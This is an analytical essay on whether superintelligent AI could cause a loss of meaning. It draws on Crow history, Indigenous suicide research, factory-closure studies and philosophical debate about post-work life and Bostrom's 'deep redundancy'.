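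Plenty Coups was guided by a dream he had sought in the wilderness, as was Crow custom. It foretold that the old life would end, but that the Crow would survive if they listened like the chickadee, a bird they associated with learning from others. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, meaning hope for something good that one doesn't yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups persuaded his people to take up farming, allied them with the United States against rival tribes, encouraged the young to go to university, and led delegations to Washington that kept large territories under Crow control. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought cooperating with the government was dishonourable. Lear refuses to say who was right, though Taylor thinks the book makes Plenty Coups look more realistic.

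*Radical Hope* describes one kind of loss but doesn't count how many Crow experienced it. In an interview for the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant, and calls the book an imaginative exercise constrained by the facts. According to the interview, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum in 2020, after a year of arguing over how to design it. At a ceremony to celebrate the exhibition, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." About a century after counting coups had stopped making sense, the idea had come back with a new meaning. The recovery isn't secure, though. When Lear first spoke on the reservation, the elders wanted to know how the Jews had survived as a people, because they weren't sure the Crow would still be there in 50 years.

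### Suicide and cultural continuity

Suicide rates can help measure the harm of losing a way of life. *Because We Love You (BeWeL)*, the protocol for a suicide prevention trial, reports that suicide was nearly unheard of among Alaska Native children and adolescents until statehood in 1959. Between 1960 and 1995 the Alaska Native suicide rate rose by about 500%, in a period when authorities forced families to live in settlements and sent children to boarding schools. *Suicide in circumpolar regions* reports that Inuit suicide rates rose later in Greenland, and later still in the eastern Canadian Arctic, with each wave worse than the one before.

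The timing suggests that the disruption caused the damage, but it doesn't show which part of the disruption was responsible. A 2007 report for the Aboriginal Healing Foundation describes how Canada's residential schools separated children from their parents for long periods, exposed them to physical and sexual abuse, and suppressed their languages. Abuse and separation raise the risk of suicide even in populations whose culture is intact.

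The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde tried to isolate the effect of culture by comparing Indigenous communities with one another. They reasoned that people who can't see themselves as the same person over time lose their reason to care about their future. Chandler had earlier interviewed teenagers in a psychiatric hospital and found that 85% of the actively suicidal ones could not give a workable account of how they remained the same person as their lives changed, while the other patients could. Chandler and Lalonde suspected that whole communities could keep or lose a similar sense of continuity.

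Their 1998 study covered 196 First Nations communities, or bands, in British Columbia. They recorded whether each band had any of six markers of what they called cultural continuity, and compared suicide rates among people aged 15 to 24 from 1987 to 1992. The rates below are deaths per 100,000 young people per year.

| Marker | Rate in communities that had it | Rate in communities that didn't |
|---|---|---|
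| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early steps to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most children in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Buildings for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Communities with none of the markers had a rate of 137.5, and communities with all six had no youth suicides at all.

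The pattern rests on small numbers. Across all the bands, 97 young people died by suicide, and the average band had only about 90 young people in it. If every young person had faced the same risk, around 60% of average-sized bands would have had no youth suicides by chance. The real figure was 57%. So the much-repeated finding that more than half the bands had no youth suicides is weak evidence that some communities were protected. The same caution applies to a national report covered by the National Observer (2019), in which about 60% of nearly 600 First Nations bands had no suicides in the sampled population.

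The result for self-government is harder to dismiss. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, and the published rate implies that two of them died by suicide. At the rate in the other communities, about 13 would have. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though two or three more deaths would have at least doubled the rate. Every community with all six markers was self-governing, so the suicide rate of zero at the end of the scale comes from part of this small group.

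Chandler and Lalonde repeated the analysis for 1993 to 2000 in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*. They added adult suicides and two more markers: whether women held most of the seats on the band council, and whether the community ran its own child and family services. Each of the original six markers was again associated with lower suicide rates, and communities with all eight had no suicides. The same communities generally had low or high rates in both periods, which is hard to explain by chance. Suicide rates had almost no correlation with poverty (r = 0.11, not statistically significant), but nearly all the communities were poor, so there were few wealthier ones for comparison.

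The chapter also states that over 90% of the youth suicides in the earlier period occurred in under 10% of the bands. That doesn't fit the original count, in which the 97 deaths were spread over 85 bands.

A more basic objection is that the markers may not measure culture. A band that runs its own fire service has gained some power over its affairs, whether or not it keeps its traditions. Loggie (2025), in *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit*, agrees with earlier critics that "local control" would be a better name for what the markers measure. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* counts five of the original six markers as signs of advocacy, protest and empowerment, and only the cultural buildings as a sign of culture. If control is what protects people, the British Columbia results are better evidence about the dangers of gradual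 disempowerment than about loss of meaning. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a community that is already doing well is more likely to win self-government.

Knowledge of a traditional language is a more obviously cultural measure. *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde, 2007) compared bands in the same province by how many members knew their own language. Youth suicide was about a sixth as common in bands where more than half did as in the others, according to *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (Oster, Grier and colleagues, 2014). In their own research, Oster and colleagues found less diabetes in Alberta communities where more people knew the language, even after adjusting for social and economic conditions. They also interviewed ten Cree and Blackfoot leaders, who thought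 self-determination was pointless unless it grew out of the traditional culture. If the leaders are right, it may be impossible to separate the effects of culture and control.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. In Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, Loggie found that suicide rates tended to fall in communities where more people came to speak mainly Inuktut at home, though the relationship was modest. Gibson, Stuart and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people*, examined 127 suicides by Indigenous people aged 10 to 19 in Queensland, Australia. The rate was 44% lower in areas where Indigenous people took more part in cultural events, ceremonies and community life. The rate had no clear link with how many people spoke an Indigenous language, but few areas had many speakers. The strongest association was with discrimination. The rate was 2.7 times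 as high in areas where more people reported it. The data couldn't show whether the ceremonies themselves helped or whether it helped to have friends and family around.

There is some evidence that culture can be part of a recovery. Among the White Mountain Apache in Arizona, youth suicides and suicide attempts fell between 2001 and 2014, after the tribe set up a system that tracked suicidal behaviour and responded to it with an emphasis on culture. The programme did several useful things at once, so the effect of culture can't be isolated.

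### When the factory closes

Industrial workers who lose their jobs usually keep their language, their religion and their country, so their experience is closer to what AI might cause. The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory shut down in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that went there in late 1931, when about three quarters of the families were living on unemployment payments, and published the results in 1933.

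Borrowing from the village library fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging, and political clubs lost members. The researchers had expected people with endless free time to use it. One of them stood out of sight and timed people in the main street, and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and kept stopping. When asked to describe their day, the men could barely remember what they had done between getting up and going to bed. The women were still running their households, and the researchers said they were unpaid rather than unemployed. Many still wanted to go back to the factory, and not just for the wages.

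This is good evidence that free time isn't worth much to people who have no reason to use it, but the people of Marienthal were also very poor. The team studied 100 families closely and classed 16 as unbroken, with an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult (counting children as fractions of an adult), 48 as resigned (30 schillings), 11 as in despair (25 schillings) and 25 as apathetic (19 schillings). The groups with lower morale had lower average incomes, and all the incomes were low, so perhaps the villagers would have read more if they had eaten better.

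A much larger case is the United States since the 1990s. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, after decades of decline, while rates in other rich countries kept falling. The increase was concentrated among people without a university degree, and its main causes were drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and alcoholic liver disease, which Case and Deaton later called "deaths of despair". In their 2020 book, they argue that lost income can't explain the increase. In their account, as good jobs for less educated workers disappeared, marriage, churches and trade unions also weakened, and many people lost the structure that gave their lives dignity and meaning.

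The effects of losing work are easier to isolate when a plant closes than during a slow national decline. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared 112 manufacturing counties near American car assembly plants between 1999 and 2016, some of which lost their plant. Five years after a closure, the rate of deaths from opioid overdoses was 85% higher than would be expected from the counties whose plants stayed open, a difference of 8.6 deaths per 100,000 people. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them had probably worked at the plant only briefly or not at all, which suggests that losing the prospect of a job can do as much harm as losing the job itself.

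The rival explanation is that far more people died because far more dangerous drugs became available. Christopher Ruhm, an economist, estimated in 2019 that changes in counties' economic conditions accounted for less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015. Abby Alpert and colleagues (2022) studied something close to a natural experiment. When the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states required doctors to fill in triplicate forms to prescribe strong opioids, and the manufacturer put less effort into marketing there. Those states received about half as much OxyContin, and their overdose deaths grew much more slowly for the next two decades. The forms are unlikely to have made people's lives more meaningful, so the difference in deaths points to the drug supply. Overdose deaths across the country also fell by about a quarter in 2024, too fast for a revival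 of working-class life to explain.

The drug supply therefore better explains how many people died. It doesn't explain who died as well, because the same drugs did much more harm in some places and groups than in others. The plant-closure results fit the idea that despair makes people vulnerable and the drug supply determines how many of them die. But when a plant closes, people lose wages, health insurance and the value of their houses as well as their purpose, and the county figures can't separate the effects of these losses.

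Sweden's welfare state softens the financial blow of unemployment, which makes it a little easier to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie (2009) followed Swedish workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988. In the first four years, suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among both men and women, and men's overall death rate was 44% higher. After that, the researchers found no lasting effect on overall mortality. Most of the workers seem to have got through the loss, but other jobs were usually available.

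### Wealth, religion and the sense of meaning

Deaths are a crude measure of meaning, and some researchers have asked people about it directly. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) used a Gallup survey of about 140,000 people in 132 countries, which asked whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, but less likely to say their lives had meaning. Almost everyone said yes in countries such as Togo and Senegal, but only about two thirds did in some rich ones, including Japan and France. People in poorer countries were more religious, which partly explained the difference even after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. Countries where fewer people reported meaning also tended to have higher suicide rates.

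This would be worrying if superintelligence made everyone rich, but the measure is crude. About 90% of people worldwide answered yes, and a yes could reflect a deep sense of purpose or just politeness to the interviewer. The data also compare different countries at one moment, so they don't show that any country lost meaning as it grew richer.

The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, later used better questions about meaning in a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood their purpose in life and how worthwhile they found the things they did. In the first results, published in 2025, richer countries again tended to score lower on meaning, though they scored well on financial security. The researchers plan to survey the same people every year, which should eventually give better evidence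 of which changes come first.

Tyler Giles, Daniel Hungerman and Tamar Oostrom studied whether the decline of religion itself contributed to deaths of despair. They point out that these deaths began to rise above their trend among middle-aged white Americans in the early 1990s, before OxyContin existed and after churchgoing had declined in the same group. To test for a link, they looked at states that repealed their "blue laws", which had kept most shops closed on Sundays. After the repeals, fewer people went to church and deaths of despair rose. This is unusually direct evidence that losing a shared practice can kill people, although shop workers also lost a common day off, and people may have been harmed more by losing company than by losing their faith.

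Whole societies have given up most of their religion and done well. The sociologist Phil Zuckerman interviewed about 150 people in Denmark and Sweden for *Society without God* (2008). Few had much religious belief, and many had barely thought about the meaning of life, but they were mostly content, in countries with little violent crime and strong public services. Denmark's suicide rate fell from about 38 per 100,000 people in 1980 to about 11 in 2007 without a religious revival. Better psychiatric care and tighter control of dangerous drugs probably explain much of the fall, which is another reason not to treat suicide rates as a direct measure of meaning.

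In 2011, Diener, Louis Tay and David Myers offered an explanation for why secular countries do so well. In countries where life was hard, religious people reported more well-being than others, apparently because religion gave them company, respect and a sense of purpose. Believers and non-believers reported about the same well-being in countries where life was easier. People can evidently get much of what religion offers from other sources, at least in prosperous and stable societies. Scandinavians also had several generations to become secular, and they kept christenings, confirmations and Christmas candles.

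### How these losses differ from what AI might do

Nearly all the worst outcomes followed losses forced on people. The Crow lost their land and their freedom of movement to a more powerful nation. Canadian officials took children from their parents. The families of Marienthal went hungry, and American car workers lost their health insurance. AI might cause none of these harms. If machines produced great wealth and governments shared it with everyone, people could lose their old roles without becoming poor or coming under foreign rule, and these cases provide little evidence of how they would feel.

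Stigma might also be weaker if nobody had a job. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt people's well-being less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Universal unemployment would take time to arrive, however. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) focuses on a transitional period in which AI has displaced some workers but much of the population still has jobs. Factory closures are a fairly good guide to that period but a poor one to a world where nobody works.

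The repeal of the Sunday trading laws, though a small change, may be a better precedent for a rich society. Some churchgoers stopped attending when shops opened at the same hour, although nobody had conquered them or made them poor. Many of the changes people expect from AI would work the same way, with a machine tutor, preacher or friend that is easier to reach than the human one.

AI could also be harder to recover from than any of these losses. The Swedish workers mostly found other employers, and secular Danes could rely on jobs, clubs and a state that needed them as citizens and taxpayers. The Crow survived partly by learning from the society that had defeated them. Plenty Coups told the young that once they knew what white people knew, white people could never oppress them again, and Crow lawyers later went to Washington to defend the tribe's land. People could learn much from a superintelligence,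 but they could not expect to catch up with it.

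## Can people who lose their work find meaning elsewhere?

When a car plant closes, its workers still live in a country where most adults have jobs. AI could put many more people in that position by taking over whole professions while society still expects people to work. A 50-year-old woman, for example, might have spent 25 years translating Portuguese into English, mostly contracts and medical leaflets, with a novel every couple of years. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether she would lose anything she couldn't get back if her clients all switched to AI and the government replaced her income in full.

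### AI and jobs in late 2026

Few people are in her position yet. US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). That rate makes the job market look a little healthier than it is, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce. But there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. In July, El Economista's *La IA no está destruyendo empleos* (2026) put unemployment across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, at 4.9%, just above the record low.

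On 1 December the OECD published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff over the past year and 39% had expanded, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Firms that don't use AI were about as likely to have cut staff (12%). A third of the AI users that made cuts said AI had played some part, which means it contributed to job losses at roughly 4% of all the firms that use it. The results in *AI impact on employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) were slightly worse. Over the previous year, the share of businesses that had shrunk their workforce because of AI was five percentage points higher than the share that had expanded it. In the same data, 62% of organisations already used AI translation, which is a bad sign for translators but doesn't show how many have lost work.

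The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US employers announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) notes that this excludes hiring freezes and vacated jobs that employers didn't refill. The count also relies on employers' explanations, and attributing layoffs to AI makes a company look better than attributing them to falling sales.

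AI has hurt beginners most so far. In the OECD survey, 47% of the employers who linked job cuts to AI said inexperienced staff had suffered more than others, and 9% said the opposite. Some industries have also shrunk. For example, US call centres employ 39% fewer people than their earlier trend would suggest, according to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. A 22-year-old who can't get a first job has a serious problem, but it differs from that of the translator, who had a career to lose.

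Experienced workers seem to find it harder to recover from losing a job. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* describes the bank's study of people who had probably lost their jobs to AI. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other laid-off workers to return to full employment, and younger people took about three weeks longer. The bank had to guess who belonged in the group from their occupation and industry, because the underlying survey had no question about whether AI was the cause.

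Much larger displacement could still come. Goldman Sachs expects AI to push about 9% of US workers, or some 15 million people, out of their jobs over a decade, though IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) stresses that this is not a forecast of permanent unemployment. Present figures also partly reflect slow adoption, since fewer than 10% of people use generative AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). Goldman's forecast assumes that displaced workers can move into other jobs, but a superintelligence could probably do those jobs too.

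### Why she might be better off

The philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that people should welcome the end of work. He defines work as activity that people do for an economic reward, so bringing up children or writing poems for pleasure doesn't count. He calls work in this sense "structurally bad" because it makes sense for each person to take a job, but the result is bad for most people when everyone does so. Employers gain arbitrary power over their staff, jobs become less secure, pay becomes more unequal, and the effort to stay employable reduces everyone's free time. He thinks technology makes all of this worse, for example by letting managers watch their staff more closely.

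Danaher accepts that some people have good jobs, and he doesn't claim that people who love their jobs are deluded, as other critics of work often have to. In *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he argues that people with good jobs should still reject the system, because they should care about other workers and because they could be its next victims.

A bad system might only need reform, such as stronger unions or shorter hours. Danaher therefore also argues that life without paid work would be better than even a good job, because people could pursue whatever they most wanted to do. In an earlier article, which Scripter quotes, he says people already find excellence, community, status and a chance to contribute in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would find more if they had the time. On this view, the translator has mainly lost her wage, which the government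 has replaced, and a lot of work translating contracts and leaflets. She could now spend three years translating a neglected poet, which no publisher would have paid her to do.

The economist Daniel Susskind argues more cautiously, in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), that the relationship between work and meaning is "highly contingent", varying with the person, the job, the place and the period. Plato gave artisans no part in governing his ideal state. Aristotle thought their life was ignoble, and mentioned a law in Thebes that barred from office anyone who had been in trade within the past ten years. Even today, many people get little meaning from their jobs. Almost 40% of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. In a survey of 17 advanced economies, only 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning.

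Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Plato and Aristotle were describing how gentlemen saw artisans, who may themselves have been very proud of their work. The gentlemen also had politics and war to occupy them, so they are not a good example of people with nothing necessary to do. People in the survey who didn't mention their work first may still find meaning in it, and work was among the three most common topics in 12 of the 17 countries.

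Researchers have found that unemployment reduces people's well-being by more than the lost income can explain. Susskind's more important point is that this evidence comes from societies where nearly everyone is supposed to work, so it may not carry over to one where most adults have no job. People there might find meaning in whatever they spent their time on instead. He therefore treats giving people an income and giving them meaning as separate problems. In the translator's case, the government has solved only the income problem. Susskind would expect the loss of meaning to vary widely between people, and many already find meaning in unpaid care or volunteering.

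### What her job gave her besides money

Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2019 that mass unemployment could leave many people with too few ways to make their lives meaningful. Kim was thinking partly of his father, who had no money problems. "Money alone doesn't give life meaning," Kim says in a summary by the university, and he suspects that many people could end up like his father.

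Kim and Scheller-Wolf start from Susan Wolf's view that a meaningful life requires people to care about something worthwhile and be able to do something about it. One of the main ways to do this is to contribute to other people's lives. In a modern economy, contributing much usually takes equipment, colleagues, managers and customers, and most people get access to these through a job. For this reason, they call paid employment a platform. They argue that without it, many people would lose "an entire class" of opportunities to create meaning, and the damage would spread into their leisure and private lives.

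The translator's platform was the publishers who chose the books, the editors who caught her mistakes and the shops that sold her translations. With a full income but no publisher, she can translate whatever she likes, though very few people may ever read it. Kim and Scheller-Wolf would still count helping to raise her grandchildren as a contribution, so she hasn't lost every way to be useful.

Rousse draws on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger in *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare* to argue that skilled work keeps people involved in a world they share with others. A carpenter's hammer, for example, makes sense only in relation to nails, a shelf and the person who will use the shelf. Rousse fears that without the obligations of work, people could become spectators of life.

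Both arguments support organised activity with other people better than they support paid employment. Lifeboat crews, amateur orchestras and free-software projects give unpaid members equipment, colleagues and someone who depends on them. A refugee centre could give the translator a platform if it needed interpreters. But the AI that took over her paid work could probably interpret there too, in which case the platform wouldn't help her much.

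Santiago Mejia thinks that this focus on individuals and their opportunities misses how much of Western culture depends on work. Children go to school partly to prepare for work, old people retire from it, and weekends are breaks from it. Strangers ask each other about it within minutes of meeting. Even people without jobs are involved, like the parent at home who thinks of the household's success as shared. Mejia calls paid work a "central organizing telos", or aim, meaning that it structures society and sets the ideals by which people judge whether they are living well.

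Mejia argues that taking work away would cause "a cultural crisis of intelligibility", in which people no longer know what a good life would consist of. He takes the idea from Lear's account of the Crow. He doesn't think the fact that many people hate their jobs counts against this, because someone with a pointless job usually wants a better one, which shows that they still accept the ideal of work.

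He also has a good answer to Susskind's suggestion that jobs matter to people because they take up so much time. He points out that people spend about a third of their lives asleep, yet sleep is not usually considered a source of meaning.

Mejia's argument fits a world without work better than it fits the transition. The translator still knows what success looks like, because her neighbours leave for the office every morning. She is like a Crow warrior who has failed to plant his stick while his friends are still planting theirs. This could well hurt more than general confusion, since the old standard still applies to her and she can no longer meet it. Confusion would come later, if so few people had jobs that asking what someone does for a living sounded odd, though by then people might have found other things to ask about each other.

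### What 25 years add

Scripter agrees with Mejia that the loss of work would be serious, but thinks his account lacks a theory of what makes a life meaningful. Lear wrote about the collapse of a culture, which doesn't necessarily make any one person's life less meaningful. Mejia could fill the gap by adopting the view that meaning consists in making sense of one's life. Scripter rejects this view, adapting an argument from the philosopher Iddo Landau. An economist who lost her job to a machine might understand perfectly how it happened, and her life would still have lost some of its value.

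This is slightly unfair to Mejia, who is concerned with practical sense. The economist can explain why she has no job and still not know what to do with her days. But Scripter is right that Mejia's account is incomplete, because an account of a whole culture can't explain why one translator who loses her job is devastated and another is relieved.

His own explanation is that meaning is both "embedded" and "thick". It is embedded because how much an activity matters to someone depends on the society around them, and thick because it comes from relationships and commitments that build up over a person's life. For the second claim, he draws on Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", which give people a reason to go on living, and on philosophers who link meaning to the identity under which someone values themselves. People need time to develop either a ground project or such an identity.

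Scripter coins two terms for what AI could do:

- A **meaning whack** is "the sudden loss of a source of meaning in a life".
- A **meaning wipe** is "the wholesale loss of a kind of source of meaning in a life", such as a skill, a role or an activity.

A whack or a wipe can happen alone. If one agency had fired the translator without warning while others were still hiring, she would have suffered a whack but could have carried on as a translator. If the profession had faded over 40 years, that would have been a wipe, but she would have had time to prepare, and fewer young people would have entered it. Scripter worries that AI could cause both at once, so quickly that people would find it hard to adapt and on such a scale that they would find it hard to find anything similar. He thinks this could be damaging even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, because the new jobs might be in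 another city or suit another kind of person.

Scripter accepts Susskind's claim that the importance of work is contingent, but uses it against the optimists. If work matters only because of how a society and its members have developed, it matters a great deal to people who have developed in a society like ours. Pottery may be just as worthwhile as translation, but a translator who has spent 25 years learning to hear the difference between two near-synonyms can't use that skill to make pots. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem": other sources of meaning exist, but a particular person may not be able to draw on them. The translator's experience may even make it harder for her to find meaning in pottery, if she can't enjoy being a beginner after decades as an expert.

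Danaher suggests that the translator could translate a neglected poet. This would let her keep her skill and much of her identity, so on Scripter's account it should be far better for her than pottery. But it would not restore her clients or professional standing, and translating might feel different if a machine could produce an equally good version in a few seconds.

Scripter accepts that people form new identities, sometimes quite suddenly. He claims only that the change can be slow and that some people never complete it, which is compatible with the optimists being right about most people. He quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who thinks that a future without work could be much better overall and that people might still reasonably grieve for what they had lost.

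### When the money keeps coming

The philosophers mostly argue from how meaning works, but a few studies have come close to testing the translator's situation. In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some people paid work, gave others the same amount of money without requiring work, and compared both with a control group. The work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that replacing someone's income doesn't replace everything a job provides. But the refugees had very little else to do in the camps, while the translator lives in a city with many clubs and libraries.

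Retirement is a closer match, because retired people lose their work, keep an income and live among people who still have jobs. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used German survey data to follow people into retirement. On average, those who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives as before. Those who had been unemployed became much more satisfied when they retired, although they had no more to do than before. The researchers argue that these people no longer felt they were failing, because nobody expects a pensioner to work.

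This result supports Scripter's point about society more than his point about personal history. If losing a career did lasting harm because the career was such a large part of the person, the people who retired from jobs should have suffered most. The result also gives some reason for hope, because a society might change what it expects of translators who lose their jobs faster than they could form new identities.

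But life satisfaction isn't the same as meaning, and retirement differs from redundancy. Most people see retirement coming, and many choose the date. They can usually also look back on a career that still seems worthwhile, whereas the translator has watched her skill become cheap. Mejia quotes a painter who has enough money to live without paid work but often feels that nobody needs her. She is only one example, but a pension wouldn't solve the problem she describes.

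### Would her grandchildren miss it?

Mejia's and Scripter's arguments concern people who grew up expecting to work. Mejia limits his claims to contemporary Western societies, and Scripter to the period before a mature society without work exists. Lederman points out that later generations who had never known work might have nothing to lament. The translator's granddaughter wouldn't have a career to grieve, and if none of her friends had jobs either, she wouldn't feel like a failure for not having one.

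When people lose meaning because they have lost their work, the loss lasts at most until they die. Someone who starts a career at 22, just before the jobs disappear, might live for another 65 or 70 years. Billions of people could be extremely unhappy in that time. But a loss-of-meaning catastrophe would have to last longer, so something would also have to stop their grandchildren from finding meaning.

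People who lose their work may struggle to find meaning elsewhere because nobody has taught them how. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that free time doesn't turn people into artists, carers or philosophers unless they learned to take such things seriously when young. According to the essay, people's attitudes to reading by late adolescence explain a third of the variation in how much they read 40 years later, and adults who lose their jobs in the next 20 years are "already formed", unlike children. Schools still mainly prepare children for employment, and the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023.

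The essay's author runs an organisation that teaches through Socratic dialogue, and so has a stake in this diagnosis. The reading figures may also be weaker evidence about adaptability than the essay suggests, because a habit can persist for 40 years if nothing disrupts it. But the basic point is sound. A generation that had never worked would need other things to take seriously, and its parents, who built their own lives around jobs, might not be well placed to pass them on.

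Danaher, though one of the optimists, calls it naive to assume that machines would take over only the work people dislike. Any technology capable of ending paid employment would probably also outdo people at scientific discovery and relieving suffering, two of the things they might have turned to instead. The translator's granddaughter might not miss having a job but still have trouble finding anything that needed her help.

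## What would be left to do if machines did everything better?

Bostrom calls the granddaughter's problem deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have useful things to do for themselves and one another. They exercise to stay fit, study to learn a language, and get up when the baby cries. In deep redundancy, people no longer need to do these things either. Tiny machines could condition a woman's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Portuguese. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental".

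Most earlier utopias stopped well short of this. In the kind that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes, people still fall ill but get excellent free health care, so presumably somebody has to nurse them. Brain editing may never work, but even without it, people could lose most of their usefulness if machines were better at research, art, teaching and bringing up children.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

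Bostrom offers five defences against the conclusion that life in such a world would be empty. The first is pleasure, the easiest to secure. People who could adjust their own brains might feel wonderful all the time and never be bored. This would save them from misery, but so would Nozick's experience machine. The Independent quotes Bostrom's phrase "pleasure blobs" for passive minds in artificial contentment, and few people would call such a life meaningful.

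Rich experience is better than pleasure alone, because its pleasure comes from attending to something worthwhile. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, imagines tourists looking out from Olympus Mons on Mars, which is more than twice as tall as Everest, and audiences enjoying better art than any human has made. These people would still be spectators, but the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think that spectators can have more meaning in their lives than Susan Wolf allows. They argue that understanding a symphony or a scientific theory takes real mental work, and that modern Western culture overrates producing things. Their argument is persuasive for a student who spends a year learning relativity, but less so for someone who has the understanding installed overnight.

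Bostrom's next defence is doing things for their own sake, such as dancing or singing. Dancing uses a person's abilities in a way that watching may not, but nothing depends on whether the person dances well or dances at all.

Artificial purposes give people something to succeed or fail at. A woman who wants to stand on top of Everest could ask a machine to fly her there. But if she wants to climb it herself, no machine can do that for her, so she still has to train. The weakness of this goal is that she chose it in order to have one, and nobody would be worse off if she gave it up.

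Purposes that come from culture and other people are harder to give up, because they depend on what somebody else wants. Bostrom calls this sociocultural entanglement. A grandmother may want a scarf her granddaughter knitted, and a machine can't make that scarf however well it knits. A family may want to keep a promise to someone who has died. Such purposes are Bostrom's best defence, since they make particular people necessary again. But they don't restore the usefulness that doctors and engineers have, and the defence fails if the grandmother stops caring who knitted the scarf.

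Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complained that the book surveys the possible answers but runs out of time on page 427 without choosing one. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) objects that Bostrom barely mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and asks his question mainly about academics like himself. This criticism is fair, because if people can live well without a purpose, they may not need most of these defences. But Buddhist monks usually spend years learning to let go of attachments, within a tradition that gives them reasons to do so, so their lives are a poor guide to how people would feel if they lost their purpose without choosing to.

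### Achievement and striving

An engineer in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) already has a mild version of this problem. When his team gets stuck, his colleagues ask why he doesn't just give the task to Claude. He does, and gets an impressive solution within a few minutes. He is happy to have it, but he minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels replaceable.

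Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, explain what he may have lost. They think the size of an achievement depends on four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- how much effort, time or other cost the person put in
- whether the person acted voluntarily.

None of these alone determines how much someone has achieved. For example, someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still achieved something, while a lottery winner has achieved very little, even though buying the ticket caused the win.

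A worker whose whole job goes to a machine loses the achievements that came with it. Danaher and Nyholm argue that workers who stay can lose them too, because automation tends to weaken the first three conditions. People who maintain the machines are like a musician's road crew, whose work matters less than the performance. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm puts in physical effort but uses no judgement. Supervisors keep more control, but even they may have little claim to the results. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not think of its winning moves and were surprised by some of them.

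Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that automation can also spread achievements to more people, or replace one kind with another. For example, someone who has never learned to program can now build a working app. This is a good answer for current tools, because the amateur still supplies the idea and keeps correcting the result. It is weaker if the machine produces better ideas and needs no correction.

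Some philosophers hold that meaning comes from aiming at something valuable, whether or not one succeeds, so perhaps trying is enough. Knell and Rüther answer, in an argument that Scripter also discusses, that nobody can rationally aim at something with no realistic chance of success. They point out that after enough failures, it makes no sense for Sisyphus even to intend to leave his stone at the top. Similarly, a chemist who knows that machines will find every useful drug long before she could has no reason to try to find one. Knell and Rüther call this a "striving gap". The chemist's situation resembles that of the Crow warrior on the reservation, who could no longer even try to count coup.

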